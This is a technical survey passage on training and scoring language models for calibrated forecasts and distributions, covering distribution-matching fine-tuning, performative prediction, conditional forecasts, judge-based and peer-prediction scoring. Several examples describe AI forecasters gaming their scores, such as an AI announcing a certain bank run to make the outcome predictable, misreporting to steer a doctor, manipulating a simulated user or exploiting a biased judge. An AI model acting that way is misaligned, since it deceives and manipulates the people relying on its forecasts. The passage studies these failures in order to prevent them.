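Both methods worked about equally well. On 12 types of distribution that the models hadn't trained on, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. Some of the benefits carried over to other tasks:

- On open-ended requests, such as naming a random city, eight of the 12 models gave a wider variety of answers. For Qwen3-14B, the share of distinct answers among 100 samples rose from 11% to 49% with the soft method. These requests don't specify a target distribution, so the result shows more variety but not more accurate proportions.
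- NoveltyBench gives credit for answers that are both different and good. Eight models improved, but GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 with the soft method, even though its answers became more varied.
- When the models wrote multiple-choice questions, most of them spread the correct answers more evenly over the four positions. But after soft training, seven models produced fewer questions in a usable format.

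The clearest decline after fine-tuning was in arithmetic, where scores on the GSM8K word problems fell substantially. On a broader set of tests, eight of the 12 original models beat both of their fine-tuned versions. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models reason less.

### Rewarding samples that match a stated target

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, used reinforcement learning instead. For each prompt they sampled a group of 64 answers and gave sample i the reward

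A_i = 2(b_i − s_i),

where b_i is the target probability of its answer and s_i is the share of the other samples with the same answer. Apart from the factor of 2, this is the earlier agreement reward with the target probability in place of the 0/1 mark for correctness.

If the target is 70% A and 30% B, and the model answers A 58 times and B 6 times, each A gets 2(0.70 − 0.90) = −0.41 and each B gets 2(0.30 − 0.08) = +0.44. On average, the update reduces the squared distance between the sampling distribution and the target. With groups of this size, subtracting the group mean moves the optimum by at most 0.016 in total variation distance.

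Simpler rewards did worse. Scoring the whole group on how well it matches the target gives GRPO no training signal, because every answer in the group gets the same reward. Using only the sign of A_i, which shows whether an answer is too common but not by how much, worked for most distributions but failed on those with many rare outcomes, where the TV distance ended at 0.60 instead of 0.10.

Even a perfect sampler rarely matches its target exactly in a finite number of draws. With 100 draws, the expected total variation (TV) distance between its samples and the target is about 0.04 for a fair coin and 0.12 for ten equally likely outcomes. Arabi and colleagues therefore measure excess TV, which is the observed distance minus the distance expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws.

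The next table shows their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 100 targets from five types of distribution that it hadn't trained on. MMLU tests general knowledge and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Method | Median excess TV | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Writing out outcomes with probabilities | 0.518 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
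| Supervised training with the log loss | 0.406 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Reward for each sample | 0.376 | 0.583 | 0.528 |

Training with the reward gave the lowest error and barely reduced general ability, but it removed only 36% of the original error. Supervised training did better when the type of distribution was familiar and only its parameters were new (0.094 against 0.161). Its main drawback was that it reduced general ability.

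Despite the paper's title, the model was trained to match the distribution described in the prompt, not its own estimate. Before this training, the model could usually name the right type of distribution and its parameters, but the probabilities it wrote out were as wrong as its samples.

A second experiment came closer to testing the model's own knowledge. Arabi and colleagues trained the model on urn draws and national opinion polls, then removed the probabilities from new prompts, so that the model had to infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country. Training still reduced the excess TV by 56% to 69%. The MMLU score fell by 2.1 points.

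### Estimating and scoring the human distribution

For opinions, the target distribution has to come from a survey. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses the standard estimate, the number of people who chose an answer divided by the number who answered the question. If the true share is 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 respondents but 6.5 points with 50, so estimates for small groups are much less reliable. Question wording, translation and the weighting of respondents add further uncertainty.

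Researchers can measure the noise in a survey by splitting the respondents in half and comparing the results. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) did this for a survey of social norms in many societies. About a fifth of the apparent variation between societies came from the choice of respondents, so even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only about 0.90 with the survey.

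The choice of score matters when there are few respondents. With one respondent, the TV distance between a stated distribution and the survey is 1 minus the probability given to that person's answer. This is the improper linear score again, with its sign reversed and a constant added. The problem can persist in small samples with more than one respondent. Suppose 90% of a group would say yes and a survey includes five of its members. All five say yes 59% of the time, so a report of 100% has the lowest expected TV distance. Expected squared distance is lowest for the honest report of 90%, because squared distance equals the average Brier loss over the respondents, apart from a constant.

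In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models' predictions of individual respondents' answers with simple predictions based on how people with the same demographics had answered. On the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the simple predictions and had worse log and Brier losses. Even a stated distribution that is much better than pooled samples can be worse than a table of real survey results.

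### Minority answers that a single number hides

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example in which people's answers to a question split 70%, 20% and 10%, but a model reports 70%, 30% and 0%. The TV distance is only 0.1, although the model has left out an answer that one person in ten gave. The next table compares this report with one that keeps the third answer.

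| Report | TV distance | Squared distance | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.1 | 0.02 | infinite |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Only the log loss distinguishes them, but it doesn't suit a finite batch of samples. An answer with a true probability of 10% is missing from 20 samples about 12% of the time, and from 50 samples about 0.5% of the time. A developer can therefore list every answer that a meaningful share of people gave, then draw enough samples to check that each one appears.

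Averages over a whole population can hide larger errors within groups. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A, and a model swaps the two percentages. Its overall distribution is correct, at 50/50, but its TV distance within each group is 0.6. Chen and colleagues found this kind of distortion in actual models. Political leaning explained only about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' answers about confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

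A model can match the distribution of answers to every question and still not simulate realistic people. Suppose half of respondents say yes to two questions and the other half say no to both. If half of the model's simulated respondents say yes only to the first question and the other half say yes only to the second, the model matches both 50/50 splits, but no real respondent gave either combination of answers.

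Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, test for this by measuring the distance from each real respondent to the most similar simulated one, based on 100 answers. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, to focus on the people the model represents worst, and divide it by the same figure for real respondents compared with each other. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people cover the population as well as another human sample would.

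On the World Values Survey, six language models had ratios of 1.20 to 1.28. Drawing every answer independently from the human shares gave 1.16, and a statistical model that also captured correlations between pairs of questions gave 1.04. Those two methods had an advantage because they had access to the real answers. But after Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the language models' shares on every question, the ratios were still 1.13 to 1.15.

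### Which report to train

When one user asks for a forecast, the stated distribution is what matters. A developer should train it with a strictly proper score against outcomes, or against individual survey answers if the question is about opinion. If the model correctly states that A has a 70% probability, it does no harm for it to always pick A when asked for a single answer.

When many users each get one sampled answer, none of them sees a stated distribution. If the answers should appear in certain proportions, as in a simulated survey or a set of story ideas, the developer has to train the sampling distribution itself, because improving the stated probabilities won't make the samples more varied.

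When there are only a few options, the model can state a distribution and an ordinary random number generator can draw each user's answer from it. The samples then follow the stated distribution exactly, including any errors in it. Baldelli and colleagues see fine-tuning as most useful when nobody can list the valid answers in advance, which rules this method out.

Training a model only to make its stated distribution and its samples agree would not make either honest. A model that states "A 100%" and always answers A is consistent, even if A is right only 70% of the time. Both need to be compared separately with outcomes or people. For samples, that means asking the same question many times, since a single answer of A could come from a model that gives that answer 70% of the time or one that always does.

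## When the prediction changes the outcome or the decision

Proper scoring rules are designed for forecasts that can't affect the outcome, such as a forecast of rain. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that the forecaster couldn't influence the event. That assumption doesn't hold when a newspaper predicts a bank run, because the prediction can cause one.

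A forecast that affects what it predicts is called a performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) credits Perdomo and colleagues with bringing the idea into machine learning, and traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that changes the world by being spoken.

### A forecast that raises its own probability

Suppose an analyst publishes a probability q that a new product will succeed, and confident forecasts attract buyers. The actual probability of success is then

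f(q) = 0.3 + 0.6q.

A report is self-consistent if it equals the probability that results from publishing it. Here that means q = 0.3 + 0.6q, so q = 0.75. If the analyst is scored with the Brier loss, her expected loss is

f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q² = 0.3 − 0.2q².

This falls as q rises, so her best report is 1, although the product then succeeds with a probability of only 0.9.

| Report q | Resulting probability | Uncertainty of the outcome | Squared reporting error | Expected Brier loss |
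|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.134 | 0.004 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

As in ordinary forecasting, the expected loss is the uncertainty of the outcome plus the reporting error. But here the analyst can make the outcome more predictable, and she can lower her expected loss by accepting a small reporting error in exchange.

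Changing the scoring rule can't remove this problem in general. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases in which the best report isn't self-consistent, even though exactly one self-consistent report exists.

To see why, suppose that reporting q always makes the event's probability q, so that f(q) = q. Every report is then self-consistent, and its expected score is G(q), the convex function from which the rule is built. A strictly convex function has no maximum between 0 and 1, so any report p between them scores less than some other report. If the forecast's influence is then weakened very slightly, so that the resulting probability is pulled a little towards p, only p remains self-consistent. But the expected scores barely change, so the other report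 still scores higher than p.

Such cases are also typical. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is self-consistent is zero, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

### How large the error can be

For a smooth rule with two outcomes, the expected score is G(q) + G′(q)(f(q) − q). If the best report is between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression must be zero there, which gives

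q − f(q) = f′(q) · G′(q)/w(q),

where w is the rule's weight function, the second derivative of G. The error is therefore large when the forecast has a strong influence, or when the rule rewards a more predictable outcome heavily compared with its penalty for misreporting.

If a change in the report moves the actual probability by at most L times as much, the error is therefore at most L times the largest value of |G′/w|, which is 0.5 for the Brier loss and about 0.22 for the log loss. When L is below 1, the best report differs from the self-consistent one by at most this error bound divided by 1 − L.

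The error can come close to the bound of 0.25. If the probability of success is 0.26 + 0.5q, where q is the reported probability, the self-consistent report is 0.52. But the report that minimizes expected Brier loss is 1, which makes the probability of success 0.76 and the error 0.24.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes/no events, some rules make the error as small as desired. These rules have slopes of the form G′(q) = e^(Kq), so G′/w is 1/K everywhere. The table compares three rules for the original product, where L is 0.6.

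| Rule | Best report | Resulting probability | Error | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Log | 0.953 | 0.872 | 0.081 | 0.134 |
| Exponential, K = 60 | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The exponential rule is accurate but impractical. With K = 60, it penalizes a small misreport near 0.75 about 10¹³ times as much as one near 0.25, so training with it would do almost nothing to make low probabilities accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

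With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. In a simulation of 948 random cases with five outcomes, using the Brier score, the average Euclidean distance between the best report and the resulting distribution was 0.10. These were simple linear cases, so they don't show how large a real forecasting system's errors would be.

### Several forecasts that would come true

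A self-consistent forecast can still be harmful. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI publishes a probability q of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

Reported probabilities of a bank run of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so it doesn't distinguish a bank that will probably survive from one that will probably fail. If the AI can make any report, it minimizes its expected loss by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 94.6% and the expected loss 0.054. The best reassuring forecast, about 0.03, leads to only an 8% chance of a run but has a higher expected loss of 0.078.

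A fixed bonus of 0.05 whenever there is no run would make the reassuring forecast the better choice. In ordinary forecasting, such a bonus doesn't change the best report. But here it gives the AI a stake in the outcome, and the developer must know in advance which outcome is desirable.

Another approach is to train the model without letting it benefit from its influence on the outcome. Suppose the analyst's first forecast is 0.5. Products with that forecast succeed 60% of the time, so she reports 0.6 next. The success rate then rises to 66%, and her later reports approach 0.75. Each time, she fits her forecast to past outcomes without considering how it will change later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to self-consistent reports under suitable conditions.

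In the bank example, this process ends at 0.1 if the first forecast is below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it is above. The first forecast may therefore lead to the bad outcome, even though the model isn't choosing the outcome for its own benefit.

Reinforcement learning can bring back the incentive to influence the outcome if each sampled forecast is published and scored against the outcome it helped to cause. Grading all the samples against one recorded outcome avoids this. However, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways in which a model might exploit its influence even without being directly trained to do so. The model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or developers might repeatedly keep the models that score best. A model trained only on historical data might also behave differently once it can affect events.

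### Forecasts for each possible action

Sometimes no forecast can be right. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large COVID-19 outbreak is above ½. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. A forecast above ½ therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1.

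The solution is to forecast the outcome of each action separately. The forecast "A large outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it" is correct whatever the officials decide. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the listed actions. If it also frightens people into staying home voluntarily, it still changes the probabilities it describes.

Conditional forecasts create another problem, because only the forecast for the chosen action is tested. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. A doctor gives whichever treatment has the higher reported chance of success, and the forecaster is scored by the Brier loss on the forecast for that treatment. If the forecaster reports honestly, the doctor chooses A, and the expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely says that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B. The forecast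 for B is honest, so the expected loss is 0.1875, and the false forecast for A is never tested.

These numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that the problem is general. If the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure both that she takes the right action and that the forecast for that action is honest.

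The problem doesn't arise if the outcome can be observed whatever decision is made, as when someone uses a weather forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes scoring a recommendation in this case by the value it would have had given the observed outcome, whether or not anyone followed it.

### Why honest forecasts for every action require randomness

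One remedy is to choose the action at random, giving every action some chance, and divide the score by the probability of choosing that action. Suppose the doctor gives the treatment with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other treatment 10%. The table compares an honest forecaster with one who reports 20% for treatment A.

| Reports for A and B | Loss if the doctor always follows the forecast | Loss if she follows it 90% of the time | The same, divided by the action's probability |
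|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.438 |
| 20% and 25% | 0.188 | 0.203 | 0.528 |

Lying still gives the lower loss in the third column, so randomness alone isn't enough. Dividing the loss by the probability of the chosen action fixes this. The doctor chooses A with probability D_A, and the loss for A is divided by D_A, so the two factors cancel. The expected total is therefore the loss for A plus the loss for B, and the forecaster can't improve it by changing the doctor's choice. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know how the decision is made, provided they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen.

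In 2011, Chen and Kash characterised all the proper rules for this setting, and Frongillo and Kash derive the result from the same convexity argument that gives ordinary scoring rules. Let P now be a table of reported probabilities, with a row for each action, and let D_i(P) be the probability of choosing action i. If outcome o follows action i, the score must be

S(P, i, o) = G(P) − G′(P) · P + G′_{i,o}(P)/D_i(P),

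where G is convex and G′_{i,o} is its slope for that entry of the table. If the forecaster believes the table Q, the probabilities D_i cancel and the expected score is G(P) + G′(P) · (Q − P), which is again the height of a tangent plane.

The formula also shows why some randomness is necessary. If action i has no chance of being chosen, its row can't affect the expected score, so the slope G′_{i,o} must be zero. The forecaster then has no strict incentive to describe that action honestly.

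In practice, the division can make the scores very noisy. If the doctor chooses B only once in a thousand cases, its loss is multiplied by 1,000 when she does. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking very bad actions even occasionally, and may not know exactly how likely they are to take each one.

### Paying for a recommendation

A decision-maker may only need to know which action is best and how well it is likely to turn out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, knowing that the decision-maker will follow the advice.

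The simplest payment is a share of the benefit. If the outcome is worth y to the decision-maker, an expert who gets a fixed fraction of y will recommend the action with the highest expected value. To learn that value as well, the decision-maker can ask for an estimate m and pay

my − m²/2.

If the expert recommends an action with expected value μ and states its value as m, the expected payment is mμ − m²/2. This is highest at m = μ, where it equals μ²/2. For positive values, μ²/2 increases with μ, so the expert recommends the best action and states its value honestly.

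Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret such payments as selling the expert shares in the project at a rising price. He keeps buying until the next share costs more than he expects it to pay, so the number he buys reveals the value he expects. They show that, apart from some special cases, every proper payment in this setting works this way. With several experts, the decision-maker must not let them bet against the project, because they could then profit from its failure.

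The reward that Damani and colleagues use to train language models is a case of this rule. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let m be the stated confidence. Correctness minus the Brier loss is

y − (m − y)² = 2my − m²,

which is exactly twice the payment above. The model recommends an answer and predicts its value. The Brier loss alone led models to give hopeless answers for the same reason that it leads the forecaster to steer the doctor towards the more predictable treatment.

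However, the payment can't get the expert to reveal more than the expected value. Suppose one treatment always gives a patient five more years of life, while another is equally likely to give none or ten. If the decision-maker cares only about the average, the expert must expect the same payment for recommending either. Otherwise, a slight improvement to the treatment with the lower expected payment would make it the better choice, but the expert would still recommend the other. Since the expected payment is the same for all distributions with the same average, it can't strictly reward the expert for reporting the true one.

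Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit by adding an assumption. If the decision-maker knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ, she can pay the expert the value of the outcome plus a strictly proper score that varies by at most Δ. The score is too small to make a worse action attractive, but it still rewards an honest distribution for the best one. In the treatment example, where a cure is worth 1, Δ could be anything below 0.25.

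### Two forecasters in competition

In Hudson's approach, two forecasters each predict the outcome of every action. The decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. Each forecaster's score is their own proper score for the chosen action minus the other's.

Suppose the first forecaster says that treatment A cures 20% of patients, while the second honestly says 50%. The doctor believes the 50% and chooses A. The first forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.34 and the second's is 0.25, so the first is 0.09 behind. If both say 20%, the doctor chooses B and both score 0, but either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A. A forecaster who exaggerates B's benefits, saying that it cures 90%, gets B chosen but also loses to an honest rival.

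The competition works because a more predictable outcome raises both forecasters' scores equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing only their own report (an equilibrium), the decision-maker takes the best action and both forecasts for that action are honest. Among rules that treat outcomes and forecasters symmetrically, only zero-sum scores can guarantee this.

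The forecasters have no incentive to lie about the other actions, but they also have no strict incentive to be honest about them. The decision-maker can create a strict incentive by sometimes choosing at random among several acceptable actions. She never has to risk taking a very bad action, as she would with a single forecaster.

The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and that each treats the other's report as fixed. The second assumption matters if the forecasters are copies of one model, because copies that always give the same report score 0 whatever that report is.

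Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, training the models to lower their log loss. The training calculation included each forecast's effect on a simulated user's choice. With ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the user's benefit both kept rising.

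In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition between two identical forecasts had almost the same effect as leaving the user's response out of the training calculation. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed the manipulation faster and more completely. Hudson suggests this was because the user tried a wider range of actions. These results show that the method can work in a small simulation, but not that it would work with language models forecasting real events.

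### Whether competition is needed

Giving two forecasters separate jobs is a simpler way to get both good advice and an honest forecast. One recommends an action and gets a share of the resulting benefit, as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme. The other predicts the outcome of that action and gets an ordinary proper score. The second forecaster can't affect the choice, and the first isn't rewarded for choosing an action with a predictable outcome. Each therefore has a reason to be honest even if they have different information, a case that Hudson's proof doesn't cover.

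The main argument for competition is that nobody has to put a value on the outcome. In the simpler scheme, the first forecaster's pay depends on that value, and Hudson warns that an action might change what the decision-maker wants or her ability to report it honestly. For example, an adviser paid according to a patient's satisfaction might recommend a treatment that impairs the patient's judgment.

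The simpler scheme, however, requires the decision-maker to value only the outcome that actually happened. Under Hudson's scheme, the decision-maker must compare complete forecasts for different actions, and so weigh many outcomes that never happen. For a complicated decision, this could be much harder than judging one result.

Competition has a clear advantage over profit-sharing when the decision-maker cares about more than the average return. A bank might want the investment with the smallest expected shortfall, the average loss in its worst cases. A share of the profits would encourage the adviser to recommend the investment with the highest average return instead. Hudson's result allows any consistent ranking of distributions, so the bank could compare the forecasts by expected shortfall.

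Every scheme also depends on asking about the right outcomes. In an example from *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), one project has a 70% chance of meeting or exceeding its target and a 5% chance of a major failure. A second project has a 75% chance of meeting or exceeding its target but a 20% chance of a major failure. An honest forecast that combined minor and major failures would make the second project look better, which could lead to the wrong choice.

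### Removing the reward for predictability

Boeken and colleagues propose correcting the score itself. A forecaster gains from manipulation by making the outcome less uncertain, so the correction subtracts an estimate of that uncertainty from the loss, leaving only the reporting error.

The correction requires at least two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast. With exactly two yes/no outcomes, y₁ and y₂, their formula simplifies to

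(q − y₁)(q − y₂).

The loss is (1 − q)² if the event happens both times, q² if it happens neither time and −q(1 − q) if it happens once. Because the outcomes are independent, the average is (q − f(q))², the squared reporting error.

In the product example, suppose the analyst publishes the same forecast for two similar products whose results are independent. Her expected loss is now (0.4q − 0.3)², which is lowest only at the self-consistent report of 0.75. If she falsely claims certainty, her expected loss is 0.01, because the forecast is wrong by 0.1 and she gets no credit for making success more likely.

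For conditional forecasts, the correction requires at least two outcomes for each action that is taken. Let p̂ be the observed success rate among n cases with the same action and forecast q. The estimated reporting error is

(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

If 6 of 10 patients recover after a forecast of 50%, the estimated squared error is 0.01 − 0.24/9, or about −0.017. An estimate can be negative, but the average over many groups of patients is the true squared error. The method is therefore proper even for small groups, although the estimates will be noisy.

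The correction removes the reward for steering the doctor towards treatment B, but doesn't stop the forecaster from doing so. If the doctor always follows the forecast, a forecaster who lies about A and is honest about B expects a loss of 0, the same as an honest forecaster. Lying about A raises the expected loss only if the doctor sometimes chooses A anyway. She doesn't need to know the probability of each choice, though she would if she divided the scores by it.

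In the bank example, all three self-consistent forecasts would have an expected loss of 0. The AI would no longer gain by announcing that a run was certain, but it would have no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance. A single bank also provides only one outcome for each forecast, so the developer would need a second, independent bank whose customers respond in the same way.

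## When there is no true outcome to score against

Developers often can't observe whether an answer is true, so they score the model against a substitute, such as a judge's verdict. A proper score elicits the distribution of whatever label the developer uses. In the earlier example, majority labels elicited the probability that most people would choose an answer, rather than the share of people who would choose it. Likewise, scoring against a judge's verdicts elicits a forecast of what the judge will decide, rather than of whether the answer is true.

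### A judge who accepts some false claims

Suppose a judge accepts every true claim and 20% of false ones. If a claim is true with probability p, the judge accepts it with probability

v = p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p.

If a judge accepts every true claim and 20% of false ones, a model scored against the judge's verdicts minimizes its expected Brier loss by reporting v, the probability that the judge accepts the claim. The best report is therefore 0.6 for a claim with an even chance of being true and 0.2 for a claim that is certainly false. Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct this error, because the model only learns v more precisely.

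A developer who knows the error rates can convert the reports back, using p = (v − 0.2)/0.8. Another option is to correct the loss, as Liu and Chen (2018) do in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*. Write L(q, 1) for the loss of a report q when the claim is true and L(q, 0) for the loss when it is false. For this judge, the corrected loss is

- L(q, 1) if the judge accepts the claim,
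- 1.25 L(q, 0) − 0.25 L(q, 1) if the judge rejects it.

A true claim always gets the loss L(q, 1). For a false claim, the average loss is 0.2 L(q, 1) + 0.8[1.25 L(q, 0) − 0.25 L(q, 1)], which equals L(q, 0). The average loss is therefore the same as if the truth were known, so the best report is p.

The correction makes the losses noisier. If a judge rejects a share e₁ of true claims and accepts a share e₀ of false ones, the gap between the two possible losses grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e₁ − e₀). For a judge who accepts 90% of true claims and 70% of false ones, the gap is five times as large as with true outcomes. If the judge accepts true and false claims equally often, the verdicts contain no information and no correction exists.

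Correcting for the wrong error rates leaves a bias. If the developer assumes that the judge accepts 20% of false claims but the real figure is 40%, the best report for a claim with an even chance of being true is 0.625. That is further from 0.5 than the 0.6 that a judge with a 20% rate would produce without any correction. A bias can remain even when the average error rate is accurate. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of well-written false claims and no badly written ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so the average is 20%. The corrected loss is then lowest when the model reports 0.25 for well-written claims that are certainly false. A model that also writes the answers, as in RLCR, would do best by giving whichever answer the judge is most likely to accept.

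Liu and Chen show how to estimate the error rates from the judges' own reports if the judges' errors are independent. Suppose 60% of claims are true and three judges each have the original error rates. Each judge accepts 68% of claims, any two both accept 61.6%, and all three accept 60.3%. These figures would also arise if 40% of claims were true and the judges tended to accept false claims and reject true ones. They fit no other case, so knowing whether most claims are true is enough to determine the error rates and the share of true claims.

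Independence is the harder requirement. If all three judges accepted the same 20% of false claims, all three figures would be 68%, and the method would estimate that the judges were perfect and that 68% of claims were true. Language models trained on similar text could easily share errors like this. *Replication Markets* (2020), which used surrogate scores for forecasts of whether scientific findings would replicate, similarly acknowledges that, without the true outcomes, it can't say much about whether it found the real best experts.

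### Replacing the outcome with an estimate

Proxy scoring rules replace the outcome with z, an unbiased estimate between 0 and 1 of the event's probability p. Squared error elicits the mean of z, so the best report is still p. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues proposed this approach in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) to score forecasts before the events are resolved. On data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, it was competitive with ordinary proper scores when there were few questions. A good estimate can be less noisy than the outcome. For an event with probability 0.7, the outcome has a variance of 0.21, while estimates with a standard deviation of 0.1 have a variance of 0.01.

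A proxy for the true outcome must be an unbiased estimate of it, given everything the forecaster knows. Suppose the proxy is a crowd's average forecast of 0.7, and one forecaster has private evidence that raises the probability to 0.9. She gets the best expected score by reporting 0.7, so she has an incentive to withhold what the crowd doesn't know.

Another language model can supply the estimate. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge that gives the probability that a solution is correct, without seeing the reference answer. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled solutions and used its probabilities as rewards to train Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key reached 76.9%, while a random reward raised accuracy by only 0.65 points.

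On problems that the original model mostly failed, the judge gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. Training on those problems still helped, but scoring confidence reports against this judge would have made them too high. A judge calibrated on one set of questions can still be biased on harder ones.

### Peer prediction, step by step

Peer prediction scores a report by how well it predicts someone else's report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones, or 65% overall. The method has three steps:

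1. Two buyers of the same product each report a good or bad experience, without seeing the other's report.
2. The organiser uses Bayes' rule to turn the first buyer's report into a forecast of the second buyer's report.
3. The first buyer gets the log score of that forecast.

| First buyer's report | Forecast that the second says "good" | Score if the second says "good" | Score if the second says "bad" |
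|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.71 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Bad | 0.54 | −0.62 | −0.77 |

After a bad experience, a buyer expects the second buyer to say "good" with probability 0.54. If she got a point for agreeing with the second buyer, she would say "good". Under peer prediction, her expected score is −0.69 if she honestly says "bad" and −0.75 if she falsely says "good". She doesn't have to calculate any of this if she trusts the organiser to do it correctly.

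The proof assumes that the organiser knows the probabilities in the example and that the buyers believe the same ones. It also assumes that the buyers' experiences are independent once the product's quality is fixed, and that different experiences lead to different forecasts. Finally, it assumes that each buyer cares only about her score and expects the other buyer to be honest.

If buyers don't expect honesty, they can score higher by ignoring their experiences. When everyone always says "good", each buyer scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. Nobody gains by being the only one to say "bad", since that scores −0.62. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that every peer-prediction mechanism has some uninformative equilibrium like this. With two people, one question and two possible reports,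 one of these equilibria always scores higher than honesty.

Later work extends a solution by Dasgupta and Ghosh that uses several similar questions. A buyer gets 1 point if she agrees with a peer about the same product, and loses 1 point if her report on a second product matches the peer's report on a third. Honest buyers agree about the same product 62.5% of the time and about different products 54.5% of the time, so they average 0.08 points. Buyers who always say "good" gain 1 point and lose 1 point, so they average 0. Buyers who all swap "good" and "bad" also average 0.08, so honesty scores no higher than a consistent relabelling.

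This mechanism doesn't require the organiser to know all the probabilities in advance. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes another way to avoid that requirement, by asking people to predict each other's reports as well as give their own.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

Peers may agree most about something other than the question. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) ask which American state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but an expert who is scored on agreement with her peers may score higher by saying Florida if she expects them to say it.

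They also describe graders who can judge an essay's quality with 70% accuracy, its writing style with 90% accuracy and its length perfectly. Suppose half of the essays are good on each measure. Under the payment for several questions, graders average 0.7² + 0.3² − 0.5 = 0.08 points if they all report quality and 0.32 if they all report writing style. If they all report length, which is the least useful information, they average 0.50, more than six times what they get for reporting quality.

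One remedy is to ask better-informed graders to predict what less careful graders would say, and to pay them more for information beyond those predictions. This assumes that experts know what non-experts believe. That seems reasonable for a geography question with a popular wrong answer, but it's less clear that a language model can separate its knowledge from its guesses in this way.

### Peer prediction with language models

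Language models can estimate the probabilities that peer prediction needs, even when the reports are long texts. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) uses one to predict a written review from another review. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to training. A separate model, called the expert, gives answer A_s the score

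log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t),

where A_t is another model's answer to the same question. The score is positive if reading A_s makes A_t easier to predict. They prove that honest answers are an equilibrium with the highest possible average score, provided the models and the expert share the same prior probabilities. With different priors, honesty is still approximately optimal if there are enough models and experts from the same population.

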